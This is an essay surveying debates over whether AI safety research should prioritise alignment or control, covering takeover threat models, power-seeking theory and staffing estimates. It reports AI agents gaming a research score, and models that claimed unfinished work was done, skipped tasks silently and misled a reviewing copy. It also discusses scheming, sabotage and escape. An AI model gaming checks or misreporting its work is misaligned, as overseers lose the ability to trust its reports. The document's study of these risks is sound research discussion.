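Richard Ngo objected to the whole idea because he thought great science comes from new concepts, which you can't compare numerically with the ones they replace. He blamed the alignment problem partly on machine learning researchers' habit of chasing scores instead of looking for deep explanations of how AI systems think, so he thought that copying this habit in alignment research was exactly backwards.

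Marks replied that people with a real insight can often demonstrate it by solving a problem that nobody else can, as the atomic physicists of 1945 did when they produced a bigger explosion per gram than their predecessors had thought possible. Ngo answered that the bigger the advance, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it will solve. He argued that if physicists after Galileo had settled on a number to improve, they would have lost most of the progress that followed, because they couldn't have known which numbers mattered. He also thought that a bad metric is worse than none, and that junior researchers in a confusing field should feel unsure what to work on.

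Marks agreed about bad metrics, but said he was proposing one particular measure, which he had developed after a lot of technical work, and that critics should explain what was wrong with it.

Two later experiments with automated researchers bear on this dispute, although neither used an auditing score. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude tried to raise a single score for how much of a strong model's potential a weaker model could bring out by teaching it. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. But their best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, and some agents gamed the score. On math tasks, for instance, one agent skipped the weak teacher and had the strong model choose the most common answer.

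Chen and colleagues made their measure harder to game. For each alignment failure, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks together, and if even one did not improve, the whole score was zero. The gains also carried over to a benchmark the researchers had kept secret. They detected cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. This supports Marks's view that a carefully designed metric can be good.

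The same study also partly supports Ngo. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that 98% of the methods proposed for sycophancy used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents improved the technique but rarely looked for a different approach. Human researchers might have tried more approaches with the same target. But no score would have led them to a failure that nobody had thought to measure, and Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too recent to have a benchmark.

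Ngo's objection may apply less to control. He told Marks that some people should do engineering, and gave better cybersecurity as an example. Much of control resembles security engineering, so Ngo could welcome a fixed target for control and still oppose one for alignment. In that case, Harris would be right that control is easier to orient around, but trying to give alignment an equally clear target would be a mistake.

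### Two fields or two kinds of reason

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, was the commenter who told Xu that much research could serve either alignment or control. He counted the theory of debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides of a question, as clearly alignment, and keeping a model off the internet as clearly control. But he listed many topics that could be either, including interpretability, capability evaluations, AI critics that check other models' work, and the search for inputs that make models behave badly.

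Auditing probably belongs on that list, since the best AuditBench tools generate varied inputs and look for bad behaviour. One reader of *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* described testing interpretability techniques on model organisms (models with deliberately planted flaws) as working "control-style". By that standard, Marks's plan for making alignment measurable is a kind of control research. Harris tentatively agreed with the reader about interpretability but didn't think the point held in general.

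Greenblatt agreed with Shah that sorting research topics isn't very productive. He said the important distinction is between believing a system is safe because the AI couldn't do anything bad without getting caught and believing it is safe because the AI wouldn't do anything bad. The two employees who trusted the same research agent differed in this way, and a single tool can help both of them.

Suppose their company has an interpretability tool that looks for signs of deception. The employee who trusts the agent's motives runs the tool on the agent and finds nothing. To rely on that result, this employee must believe that the tool would detect whatever form of misalignment the agent might have. The other employee assumes that the agent is hostile and measures how often the tool and the company's other safeguards together stop deliberate sabotage attempts. Greenblatt thinks the control argument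 is often more straightforward, and suggests that people working on topics such as debate should sometimes think explicitly about how their research would contribute to that argument.

If Shah is right, the two groups of projects Harris compares overlap. An interpretability researcher who wants a clearer target may be able to keep the same topic and ask what the current project would contribute if the AI were hostile. A recommendation such as Harris's eight-to-one ratio also becomes hard to apply, because many projects could count on either side.

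Harris can accept Greenblatt's distinction and still claim, more narrowly, that researchers can more easily tell whether a result helps show that an AI couldn't cause a catastrophe than whether it helps show that the AI wouldn't. The difficulty of choosing realistic test models for audits supports this claim. Shah's objection also doesn't help researchers whose topics are clearly alignment. Those working on the theory of debate, for example, still have to decide which alignment failures the theory should prevent.

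## Why some who grant the point still put alignment first

A control researcher could have a clear goal, achieve it and still do little to prevent a catastrophe. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025), John Wentworth argued that this was true of most control work because it deals only with scheming by early transformative AI, which he considers a small part of the total risk. He did not object that the field is vague or that its problems are too hard.

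Wentworth uses a deliberately simple model in which early transformative AI, of roughly human ability, comes before superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone has already solved hard technical problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. Early AI matters in this model mainly because people will ask it to solve those problems, and it could fail without any hostile intent.

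Wentworth says that many researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 2% and 20% because that is how likely they think an early AI is to scheme successfully. He finds these numbers sensible for that risk, but thinks most of the danger comes later.

### Wrong answers that look right

In Wentworth's main scenario, a company builds an early transformative AI that speeds up research enormously. The company's alignment team asks the AI how to align a superintelligence, and it replies with what Wentworth calls slop, meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The team believes the proposal because they have only worked with weaker systems and can't test it on a real superintelligence without risking the disaster they want to prevent. The company adopts the proposal and lets its AI improve itself, and if anyone discovers the mistake, it is too late to correct it.

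Nobody in this story lies, and the AI never tries to get past a safeguard. Perfect control would have made no difference.

Wentworth adds several variants. In some, people are at fault because the company's leaders never consult the alignment team or want it only for publicity, or because a large organisation distorts a good solution while carrying it out. In others, the AI flatters the researchers by telling them their favourite ideas will work. If they ask it to criticise its own proposal, it finds arguments that satisfy them, because that is easier than solving the problem. The proposal could still be wrong even if someone examined the AI and correctly concluded that it isn't scheming. Adding more stages to the model doesn't help, since each generation of AI then has to help align the next.

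One commenter asked why Wentworth had singled out control, arguing that no technical research can fix bad leadership and that the other failures threaten every branch of AI safety. Wentworth answered that leaders and regulators find it much easier to act well in a field that somebody understands deeply. He also conceded that other branches share the problem. He expects most present-day alignment methods to break down after fairly minor changes in AI, let alone the jump to superintelligence. So his argument favours only alignment research that might still apply to a superintelligence, which is a small part of current alignment work.

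### A crux that nobody debated

Shlegeris replied that this was a reasonable account of control's limitations, but it didn't persuade him that control should get less than about 20% of safety research. Preventing early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research seemed to him "quite robustly good", and he thought sceptics bore some burden of proof. He admitted he had never justified a numerical estimate in detail, which would require him to forecast, for example, whether an escaped AI might push developers into building a superintelligence they couldn't control.

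Shlegeris also said that control includes getting useful research out of AIs that are scheming against their users, although the field had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that was technically simpler. He wanted people to work on getting good research out of AIs that aren't scheming too, but considered that a different problem. So even on his definition, Wentworth's main scenario falls outside control.

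About eight months later, Wentworth returned to the discussion because he thought some readers had assumed it was his turn to answer. As he saw it, Shlegeris had accepted the limitations and added only that scheming seemed intuitively important. Wentworth expected scheming by early AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, while Shlegeris expected the opposite. Wentworth wrote that they had found the crux but "we haven't had that debate", and he was content to leave it there.

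In the original comments, Wentworth suggested that even AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann might not scheme effectively, because they might fail to cooperate with one another or because people could catch them by reading their written reasoning. OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents had found no scheming by May 2026, which is consistent with his suggestion. But Bowen Baker of OpenAI warned at *ControlConf 2026* that the ability to monitor AI reasoning is fragile.

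They also disagreed about how easily people could check an AI's work. Shlegeris imagined asking an AI a question that would take a person eight hours to answer. He suggested asking for an explanation, then asking again in different words and comparing the results, because he thought a lying AI would struggle to give the same false explanation twice. Wentworth replied that wrong answers often agree. A question may lead to one particular mistake, or most experts may believe something false and have rewarded the AI in training for repeating it. He claimed only that solving this problem would take more than asking the question twice, not that it would be very hard.

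Some of the newer evidence about slop comes from a leading advocate of control. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks whose results were hard to check, the models often oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and run some further tests, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. Having another copy of the model review the work helped, but the first copy's write-up sometimes misled the reviewer, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told it exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

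Greenblatt mainly blames the problems he saw on training that rewards models for work that looks good to the grader, and he doesn't think the models were sabotaging him. He was using them in an unusually demanding way, and newer models have since replaced them. He gave a 70% chance that the problems would shrink greatly within a year on tasks like his. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work that experts disagree about and no program can check, which is the kind of work Wentworth's scenario depends on.

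He adds that the same flaws in training could eventually produce a schemer. If he is right, slop and scheming partly share a cause, and evidence of one should make people somewhat more worried about the other. Wentworth instead treats the total risk as fixed, so a larger share from one means a smaller share from the other.

### Work that is hard to check

Wei Dai had raised a similar problem about misaligned but controlled AIs in a 2024 reply to Xu. Dai agreed that such AIs could help with the parts of alignment that are easy to verify, but argued that people would have no good reason to trust their work on the parts that are philosophically confusing. Dai expected people to use these AIs to control more powerful ones instead, which would continue the same situation in a more fragile form. The AIs might also persuade some people to trust alignment work that they shouldn't.

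Dai had similar doubts about easy alignment methods that don't scale to stronger AIs, but considered relying on control the worse plan because researchers might at least learn something about the harder problem from those methods.

Greenblatt answered that a lot of helpful alignment work doesn't depend on resolving conceptual puzzles. He also doubted that checking was as hard as Dai thought, partly because people might need to check only a small part of what the AIs produced. He added that the AIs wouldn't have to solve alignment for superintelligence. He proposed aiming for AIs that outperform top human experts in every relevant field, including philosophy, and are aligned well enough for people to let them decide what to do next.

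He thought it would be difficult, but not impossible, to reach that point with about 95% confidence by using huge amounts of AI labour on experiments. Even without that confidence, he thought the labour might cut the risk by roughly a factor of four. Control could also give people time to study dangerous AIs, make the case for a pause or develop alternatives such as emulated human minds. Xu hoped to leave the philosophical questions to a "long reflection", when humanity would settle them without hurry, and to use control to keep that option open.

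Chen and colleagues' study of ten alignment failures supports the first part of Greenblatt's answer. They compared methods developed by AIs with ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. On all seven failures for which people proposed ideas, the best AI method beat the best human one, and the AIs took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Starting the AIs from a human idea didn't improve their results. The comparison favors the AIs, because the people had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. Still, the AIs cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150.

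In this study, Chen and colleagues used benchmarks to decide whether a method worked, so nobody had to judge a confusing argument. They chose well-characterized failures partly for that reason, and one version of their paper is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Dai had already conceded the parts that are easy to verify.

The UK AI Security Institute has since published a fuller version of the worry about the other parts. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AIs doing the research could mislead everyone even if they are not scheming. Somebody eventually has to combine all the research into an estimate of whether the next AI is safe. This involves "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If people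 train AIs to win approval on such tasks, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice.

The estimate can go wrong even if every paper is sound. Suppose researchers start with a 50% chance that the next AI is a schemer, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 1,024, a risk of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers rest on the same false assumption and therefore show nothing. The risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, fifty times higher. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to make this problem worse, because copies of one model have the same training and probably the same blind spots.

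In most sciences later work exposes such mistakes, but a company might release a dangerous AI before that happens. Bowkis and colleagues recommend research on how to train AIs to do hard-to-check work well and how to help people judge it. Most of that research is closer to alignment than to control. Greenblatt's own 2026 post supports the same conclusion. He expects people will soon have to rely on AIs for nearly all safety work, and says this would require AIs to do very well on the kind of task where he found them worst.

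Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) lists many ways that having AIs do alignment research could fail, but concludes that people should still try extremely hard to make it work, because he thinks it would be unwise to count on any of the alternatives.

### Finding the bottleneck

Wentworth had also made a more general objection to Xu's case for control. He pointed out that Xu had called control tractable and neglected, but not important. He accused Xu of an "epsilon fallacy", meaning that Xu counted a project as useful if it added any value at all (mathematicians use epsilon for a very small quantity). Wentworth argued that everything has bottlenecks, and that work that doesn't address one is "approximately useless". He would rather have a thousand people work on a major bottleneck, each with little chance of success, than have them make steady progress on something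 else.

Xu replied that one should consider how much extra effort would reduce a risk, not how big the risk is, and considered it a fallacy to assume that any sufficiently large problem is worth working on. Xu also doubted that anyone could find the bottlenecks of such a confusing project just by thinking. People usually find them by trying things. If a project succeeds, it rules out one place where the bottleneck might have been, and if it fails, it gives some evidence that the bottleneck is there.

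Wentworth accepted that this was a reasonable objection in general, but thought people already knew enough about AI safety to say where the bottlenecks are. Xu suspected the two of them really disagreed about how to tell when one knows enough.

In the four-task study from the beginning, collecting the data takes six weeks. Suppose that writing the software will take either three weeks or nine, with equal probability, and that an assistant could save two weeks on either task. Help with the data makes the study finish sooner only if the software takes three weeks, and help with the software does so only if it takes nine. Either choice saves one week on average, so the planner has no reason to prefer one. But a planner who is 90% sure that the software will take three weeks should expect to save 1.8 weeks from help with the data and only 0.2 weeks from help with the software.

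Wentworth resembles the second planner. He thinks people can already tell what is on the critical path and that most control work isn't. If he's right, control researchers are agreeing on the wrong direction, so it hardly matters that they find it easy to agree.

Xu is closer to the first planner, who thinks every project has only some probability of being on the path. Nobody can then know that they are staying on it, so Harris can claim only that control researchers can more easily agree on what a useful project would be if control turned out to be necessary. On Xu's view, a clear target also helps people learn where the bottleneck is, because they learn more from a project that plainly succeeds or fails than from one whose results they can't interpret.

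A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* assigned made-up risks of disaster to Wentworth's two stages, 10% for the first and 99% for the second. The chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9%. The commenter then supposed that a billion dollars would roughly double the odds of surviving either stage.

| Where the money goes | First-stage risk | Second-stage risk | Chance of surviving both |
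|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10% | 99% | 0.90% |
| Control | 5% | 99% | 0.95% |
| Alignment | 10% | 98% | 1.80% |

Alignment gains eighteen times as much as control, as Wentworth would expect. The commenter still argued from these figures for funding both, because even the smaller gain is worth far more than a billion dollars if humanity's survival is at stake. The ranking depends on which stage is more dangerous, and if the two risks are swapped, control gains eighteen times as much as alignment.

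### The control window

Harris grants that control is easier to orient around but still puts alignment first, for a different reason from Wentworth's. Harris defines the "control window" as the range of AI capability in which control research prevents a takeover that would otherwise succeed. How much alignment research people could get out of AIs that would otherwise take over depends on this window.

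Harris measures capability in invented "intelligence points". Suppose an AI needs at least 200 points to take over in a world without control research, and a good basic set of precautions raises that threshold to 225. The control window then runs from 200 to 225, because a weaker AI would fail even without the precautions and a stronger one would succeed despite them.

The value of the window is the total alignment research that AIs do inside it. On a graph of research speed against capability, this is the area under the curve between 200 and 225. A window is therefore more valuable if it is wider, or if it comes later, when AIs are more capable and do more research. If AIs at 250 did three times as much useful work as AIs at 200, adding five points to a window near 250 would be worth about three times as much as adding five points near 200.

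Harris expects the control window to be narrow. Taking over the world is hard, so any AI that can do it must already be very capable and able to solve problems that nobody trained it on. By then companies will have taken the cheap and effective precautions, so the next control researcher has to find something else that works on an AI above 225 while the AI tries to make it fail. Harris also expects the window to close early, because AIs are likely to be good at the particular skills needed to defeat safeguards.

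In Harris's view, alignment researchers have no such opponent, because their difficulties come from training algorithms and data. They may need new methods as AIs improve, but the difficulty should grow more slowly than the AIs' capability. Current training also gives them a fairly good start. Models first learn to imitate human writing and examples of good behaviour, and Harris thinks completely erasing the effect would take a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. Harris counts an AI as aligned if its motives are good enough to rule out a takeover, a much lower bar than Wentworth's.

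Harris thinks people often hold alignment to a higher standard than control. They ask whether an alignment method would work on a superintelligence, but ask only whether a control method would work on early systems. If both are judged by whether they can keep AIs safe long enough to help align their successors, alignment looks much more promising. One commenter who had favoured control admitted applying this double standard.

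Jan Leike, who also prefers alignment, accepts control in *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* as an extra layer of protection that takes little effort to add, in case a model is less aligned than its developers think. He is much less willing to rely on control to use a model that they know isn't aligned enough. Developers would then have to know the limits of what the model could do, and he doubts that red teams can establish them, especially for something as fuzzy as sabotaging research.

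Control researchers partly agree with Harris about how capable AIs can get before control stops working. Answering questions under Xu's post, Greenblatt described three levels of AI. The first are about as clever as a decent software engineer and speed up research and development tenfold. The second outperform top human scientists in almost every area, and the third are slightly cleverer than any human. Greenblatt thought control would probably be breaking down by the third level unless it turned out to be easy or people did it very well. Shlegeris was a little more optimistic, and told Wentworth that control would probably still reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" AIs.

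Where the window starts is more disputable. A commenter pointed out that an AI too weak to take over could still have long-term goals and act on them, for instance by sabotaging alignment research. Suppose control stops an AI scoring 150 from corrupting the training of a later model that scores 220. The later model might then be harmless, even though no AI in the window had to be restrained. Harris's definition doesn't count this as a benefit of control.

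Speakers at *ControlConf 2026* described an early and a late story about when control matters most. In the late story, people have to contain a power-seeking superintelligence, and Harris's doubts apply fully. The early story, in which an AI sabotages its successor before superintelligence exists, is much closer to the commenter's objection. Several talks used an AI Futures Project forecast of automated coders in mid-2028 and superintelligence in mid-2029. These were 25th-percentile dates, so the forecasters thought later dates more likely than not.

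Another commenter disagreed with Harris about which field faces the tougher opponent. Training adjusts a model to score well on whatever its developers measure, so the model learns to exploit any flaw in their measure of good behaviour. Control researchers can avoid training against some of their checks, and then they have to worry only about the model itself. This commenter would rather contend with the model than with the training process, and expected control to keep working long after alignment had failed. Harris had anticipated the point about training and thought people overstated it. Neither offered a measurement that would settle which opponent is tougher, and Harris's preference for alignment depends heavily on the answer.

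Harris adds that even a successfully controlled AI might produce slop, because a misaligned AI has no reason to do its best. An aligned one would at least try. But Wentworth's scenario and Greenblatt's experience suggest that an AI can produce slop even if it isn't scheming.

### How Harris gets to eight to one

Harris turns these judgements into a recommendation about staffing. The recommendation starts from the estimate that, of 750 people, 180 work in alignment and 40 in control, a ratio of 4.5 to 1.

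Control gets a boost for being neglected, since a newcomer to a smaller field should find more good ideas that nobody has tried. Harris guesses that control will run out of ideas twice as fast, which halves this advantage from 4.5 to about 2.25, and calls the result a twofold boost. But Harris also judges control to be about a quarter as impactful as alignment, mainly because of the control window.

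Harris doesn't write down a formula, but a simple one reproduces the answer. Let A be the number of alignment researchers and C the number of control researchers, and suppose the value of adding one more person falls in proportion to the number already there:

value of one more alignment researcher = 4 / A

value of one more control researcher = 1 / (2C)

The 4 is the difference in impact, and the 2 reflects how quickly new ideas in control run out. With today's numbers, the values are 4/180 and 1/80, so an extra alignment researcher is worth about 1.8 times as much as an extra control researcher. They are equally valuable when A is 8 times C, the ratio Harris recommends.

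Harris would reach this ratio by drawing people from other areas, such as interpretability, rather than from control. If control stays at 40 people, alignment needs 320, so 140 would have to come from the 530 or so who work on neither. Harris also says that being wrong by a factor of two wouldn't be terrible, and the present ratio is within a factor of two of the ideal. This calculation therefore gives someone already working on control little reason to leave.

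Harris adjusted the headcounts from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which counted 620 people at active technical organisations and 11 at organisations classed as AI control, ten of them at Redwood. The analysis puts each organisation in a single category, so all 40 people listed at Anthropic fall under interpretability, even though the company has a control team. One academic commented that the count also leaves out many safety researchers whose employers don't call themselves safety organisations. But the ideal ratio in the formula above doesn't depend on the headcounts, which affect only how far the field is from that ratio.

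None of these calculations includes a separate term for how easy it is to orient research around control. Suppose that half of all alignment work misses the central issue, and that the fourfold difference in impact assumed none of it did. An average alignment researcher would then achieve half as much, so the 4 in the formula would become a 2 and the ideal ratio would fall from 8 to 1 to 4 to 1. That is slightly below the present ratio, so there would no longer be a case for moving people into alignment. An even split would be justified only if about seven-eighths of alignment work missed the central issue.

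But the fourfold figure may already include this effect. Harris settled on it after discussing how much easier control is to orient around, and explained it only as a judgement based on the earlier arguments. Halving the figure could count the same effect twice.

If half of the 180 alignment researchers are missing the central issue, only 90 are working on it, which should leave more good ideas for the next person who does. A newcomer would be half as likely to work on the right problem but would contribute twice as much there. With the formula used here, these effects cancel exactly and the ideal ratio stays at 8 to 1. Whether misdirected work should change the ratio therefore depends on whether good ideas or researchers working on the right problem are scarcer, and Harris doesn't estimate this.

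### What the proposed shares refer to

Other people's proposals sound far more favourable to control, but they refer to different wholes and count different work.

| Who | Proposed share for control | Share of what | What counts as control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | About 50% | Readers of the post, divided between alignment and control | Keeping people safe and AI useful even if it is misaligned |
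| A commenter replying to Xu | 50% | Researchers | Control plus technical governance and public demonstrations of danger |
| Greenblatt, replying to Xu | About 20%, or 30% inside AI companies | All AI safety work | Only work that doesn't look inside the model |
| Shlegeris, replying to *The Case Against AI Control Research* | Not convinced it should be below about 20% | All safety research | Stopping schemers and getting useful research out of them |
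| Harris | About 11% (8 to 1) | Alignment and control together | Mainly preventing takeovers |
| One commenter on Harris | 20–25% (3 or 4 to 1) | Alignment and control together | As Harris |
| Another commenter on Harris | 25–33% (2 or 3 to 1) | Alignment and control together | As Harris, plus reducing ordinary cheating |

Harris's headcounts allow the three views to be compared on a common scale. Xu's half of the 220 people in alignment and control would be 110. Greenblatt's 20% of all 750 people in the field would be 150, which is more than Xu's figure even though Greenblatt was counting only one kind of control. Harris would leave control at about 40 people, or 5% of the field. The field has grown since Xu and Greenblatt wrote in 2024, and neither was thinking of these totals, but different definitions alone can't explain the gap between 40 and 150.

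The commenter who preferred 3 or 4 to 1 gave a reason that Harris agreed was missing from the calculation. AI companies already want their models to be better aligned in the near future, partly for competitive reasons, so researchers who push for this may achieve less than they think. The recommended ratio covers everyone, including staff at the companies. So if the companies had sixteen people on alignment for each one on control, Harris would want researchers elsewhere to aim for about 5 to 1.

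The other commenter thought control methods would be useful well before any AI could take over. If a model cheats on 10% of difficult tasks and control methods reduce this to 2%, alignment researchers who rely on the model get better work from it. Control would then partly address slop, a problem Wentworth had said it ignores.

Redwood Research has also recommended that a company with two safety teams put the better one in charge of control and the other in charge of making scheming less likely. Greenblatt explained to Shah that this was advice for a company expecting dangerously powerful AI within about a year. Someone could follow it when the time comes and still agree with Harris about which research to do before then.

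## How far researchers agree on what a takeover attempt would look like

Harris's premise is that researchers agree more about what a misaligned AI's takeover attempt would look like than about why an AI would become misaligned. But they can agree about the general danger of takeover and disagree about the details, or the reverse.

| Subject | A view that researchers might share |
|---|---|
| The danger | Takeover by a misaligned AI is the most likely way for AI to cause a catastrophe |
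| The needs | The AI would have to keep running after people tried to stop it |
| The routes | The attempt would probably begin inside the company that built the AI |
| The tactics | The AI would take certain steps in a certain order |

A researcher who fears war more than takeover could still accept the view about needs. Agreement about needs and routes matters most for Harris's argument, because a control researcher can design a project around either. Agreement about the danger matters later, when Harris concludes that control projects are on the critical path.

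### Whether takeover is the main danger

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports the answers that 75 researchers gave in August 2020. The survey went to 135 people at leading organisations in AI safety and governance. They had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had happened:

- **Superintelligence.** A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
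- **Influence-seeking.** Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and humans permanently lose theirs.
- **Easy-to-measure goals.** AIs pursue measurable targets instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- **War.** Developments in AI worsen a war between humans.
- **Misuse.** People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe.

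The median probability for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Although these medians were similar, respondents disagreed a lot. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

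The first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total. The medians for the individual scenarios add up to at most 37.5%. An example with three hypothetical researchers shows how the median total can exceed the sum of the medians.

| | Superintelligence | Influence-seeking | Easy-to-measure goals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 30% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
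| Researcher B | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Researcher C | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

These three agree exactly on how much of the danger comes from misaligned AI but disagree on the form it would take. The real respondents may have resembled them, but other patterns of answers could produce the same gap. The survey's summary doesn't show how much the totals varied.

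The 50% also includes catastrophes without a takeover attempt, because AIs that pursue easy-to-measure goals might never try to seize power. The average answer for each of the five scenarios was between 15% and 18%. Averages, unlike medians, can be added, so respondents on average put only 30% to 36% of the probability on the two scenarios in which AIs clearly seek power, superintelligence and influence-seeking. Some of the "other scenarios" may also have involved takeover attempts.

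These figures are rough as well as old. The survey counted any catastrophe that people could have avoided by handling AI differently, including a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases. The scenarios also overlapped. The survey's organizers advised readers to treat the results cautiously and said they would do many things differently next time.

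In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) found a similar division in interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted the story of takeover by a misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight didn't necessarily disagree, because not every topic came up in every interview. Four people thought any catastrophe would come from a chain of events too complicated for a simple story to capture. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of disastrous, permanent inequality at about 5%. Alex Turner thought an AI might take over, but only because a person had told it to.

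All 17 interviewees took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the wider AI research community may be more divided. However, McLean couldn't interview anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a historically influential safety organisation that several interviewees criticised. Including its staff might have made the group look more worried about takeover.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes similar disagreement among experts. Some consider it implausible that AI systems will escape human control, while others consider human extinction plausible. They disagree about what future AIs will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. The report doesn't say how many experts hold each view, so it can't show whether the disagreement has narrowed since 2020, but it gives no sign of a consensus.

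### Losing control without a takeover attempt

Part of the disagreement about the danger concerns catastrophes that involve no takeover attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer direct events.

Suppose a company lets an AI set its budgets because the AI does this better than the finance team. It later hands over hiring for the same reason, and then the choice of research projects. Its competitors do the same, so taking the decisions back would mean losing business. After ten years, nobody at the company understands its operations well enough to overrule the AI. Every test for sabotage could have found nothing, because no AI ever tried to gain power.

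Daniel Filan described a larger version to McLean. In it, AIs run an economy that hardly needs people, and at some point it stops making sense for people to be in charge. Humans end up in something like a wildlife preserve, which Filan suggested might be Australia.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI might disrupt society so badly that nobody is in control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems. Wentworth's scenario, in which an AI's plausible but wrong advice leads to disaster, doesn't require a takeover attempt either.

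Researchers who write about takeover often leave these possibilities out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, covers only the active kind in its chapter on loss of control. A reader of such work could easily conclude that experts agree on how people would lose control, when they have only chosen to discuss the same part of the problem.

None of this contradicts Harris's premise, which concerns only what a takeover attempt would look like, but it limits what follows from that premise. If passive loss of control is the greater danger, control researchers could agree completely about takeover attempts and still not be working on the most important problem.

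### What an AI would need, whatever it wanted

There is a good theoretical reason to expect researchers to agree more about an AI's needs than about its motives. Suppose one version of the company's research agent wants to prove as many theorems as possible, and another wants to keep its performance scores high for ever. Either would fail if the company switched it off or trained it to want something else, and either could use more computing power. So a researcher who doesn't know which version the company has built can still guess what it would try to secure.

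Philosophers use the term "convergent instrumental goals" for goals that help achieve many others. Power is the most general example. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) works out how much this idea lets us predict about an agent when we know nothing about its final goals.

Tarsney represents a choice as a decision tree. Each branch leads to a new position, where the agent has a set of strategies available. Each strategy gives every possible final outcome a probability. An agent has more power in a position that lets it choose from a wider range of such probabilities. Tarsney assumes that the agent's goals are random, with no outcome more likely than another to be the one it prefers, and that the agent always picks the strategy with the best expected result.

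If one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position widens the agent's options in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small loss or risk to reach it. Survival, information and resources roughly fit this description. An agent that survives has choices that a destroyed one lacks, and it can still choose to do nothing. An agent can ignore information that turns out not to help. Money or computing power helps with almost any project.

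Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and for some of these the method gives no answer. Tarsney proves this with an example that works for any number of outcomes above two. With four outcomes, the agent in one position can rule out a single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other position, it can raise the probability of a single outcome to one half, leaving the other three at one sixth each. The table gives the agent's chance of an outcome it likes.

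| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: likes three of the four | 100% | 83% |
| Hard to please: likes only one | 33% | 50% |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please one wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Nobody can predict which position an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney shows that no complete ranking of positions by power could avoid this problem.

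The difficulty mostly disappears when absolute power is available. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can't do better in any other position, whatever it wants, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore concludes that the theory predicts most about AIs with a good chance of gaining such power, and much less about AIs in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people fall far short of absolute power and seeking more of it is risky.

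For control researchers, this means that motives should matter least for the most capable AIs. But an early transformative AI may be unable to seize lasting power by itself, so it would have to choose among partial gains, and its choice could depend on its motives.

David Thorstad is more sceptical about the whole approach. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines earlier mathematical arguments that AIs will tend to seek power, and separates three claims that people often run together:

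- Power would help an agent achieve many different goals.
- Many agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an AI might find power useful and still refuse to sacrifice humanity to get it. Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish the third claim, the one that matters for an existential catastrophe.

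He also objects to how the theorems portray AIs and their designers. The theorems assume an AI clever enough to defeat humanity but model its mind with simple forms of reinforcement learning. They assume almost nothing about the designers, although the designers' choices affect what the AI will want. Some of the threats the theorems describe might have easy technical fixes. The theorems are also often about agents with little moral understanding or motivation, even though existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements.

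Tarsney wrote partly in response to this kind of criticism, and he avoids some of the earlier theorems' narrow assumptions. But his result doesn't establish Thorstad's third claim either, and he doesn't say it does. He leaves open whether real AIs will have anything like random goals, and whether developers will find it hard to remove a tendency to seek power.

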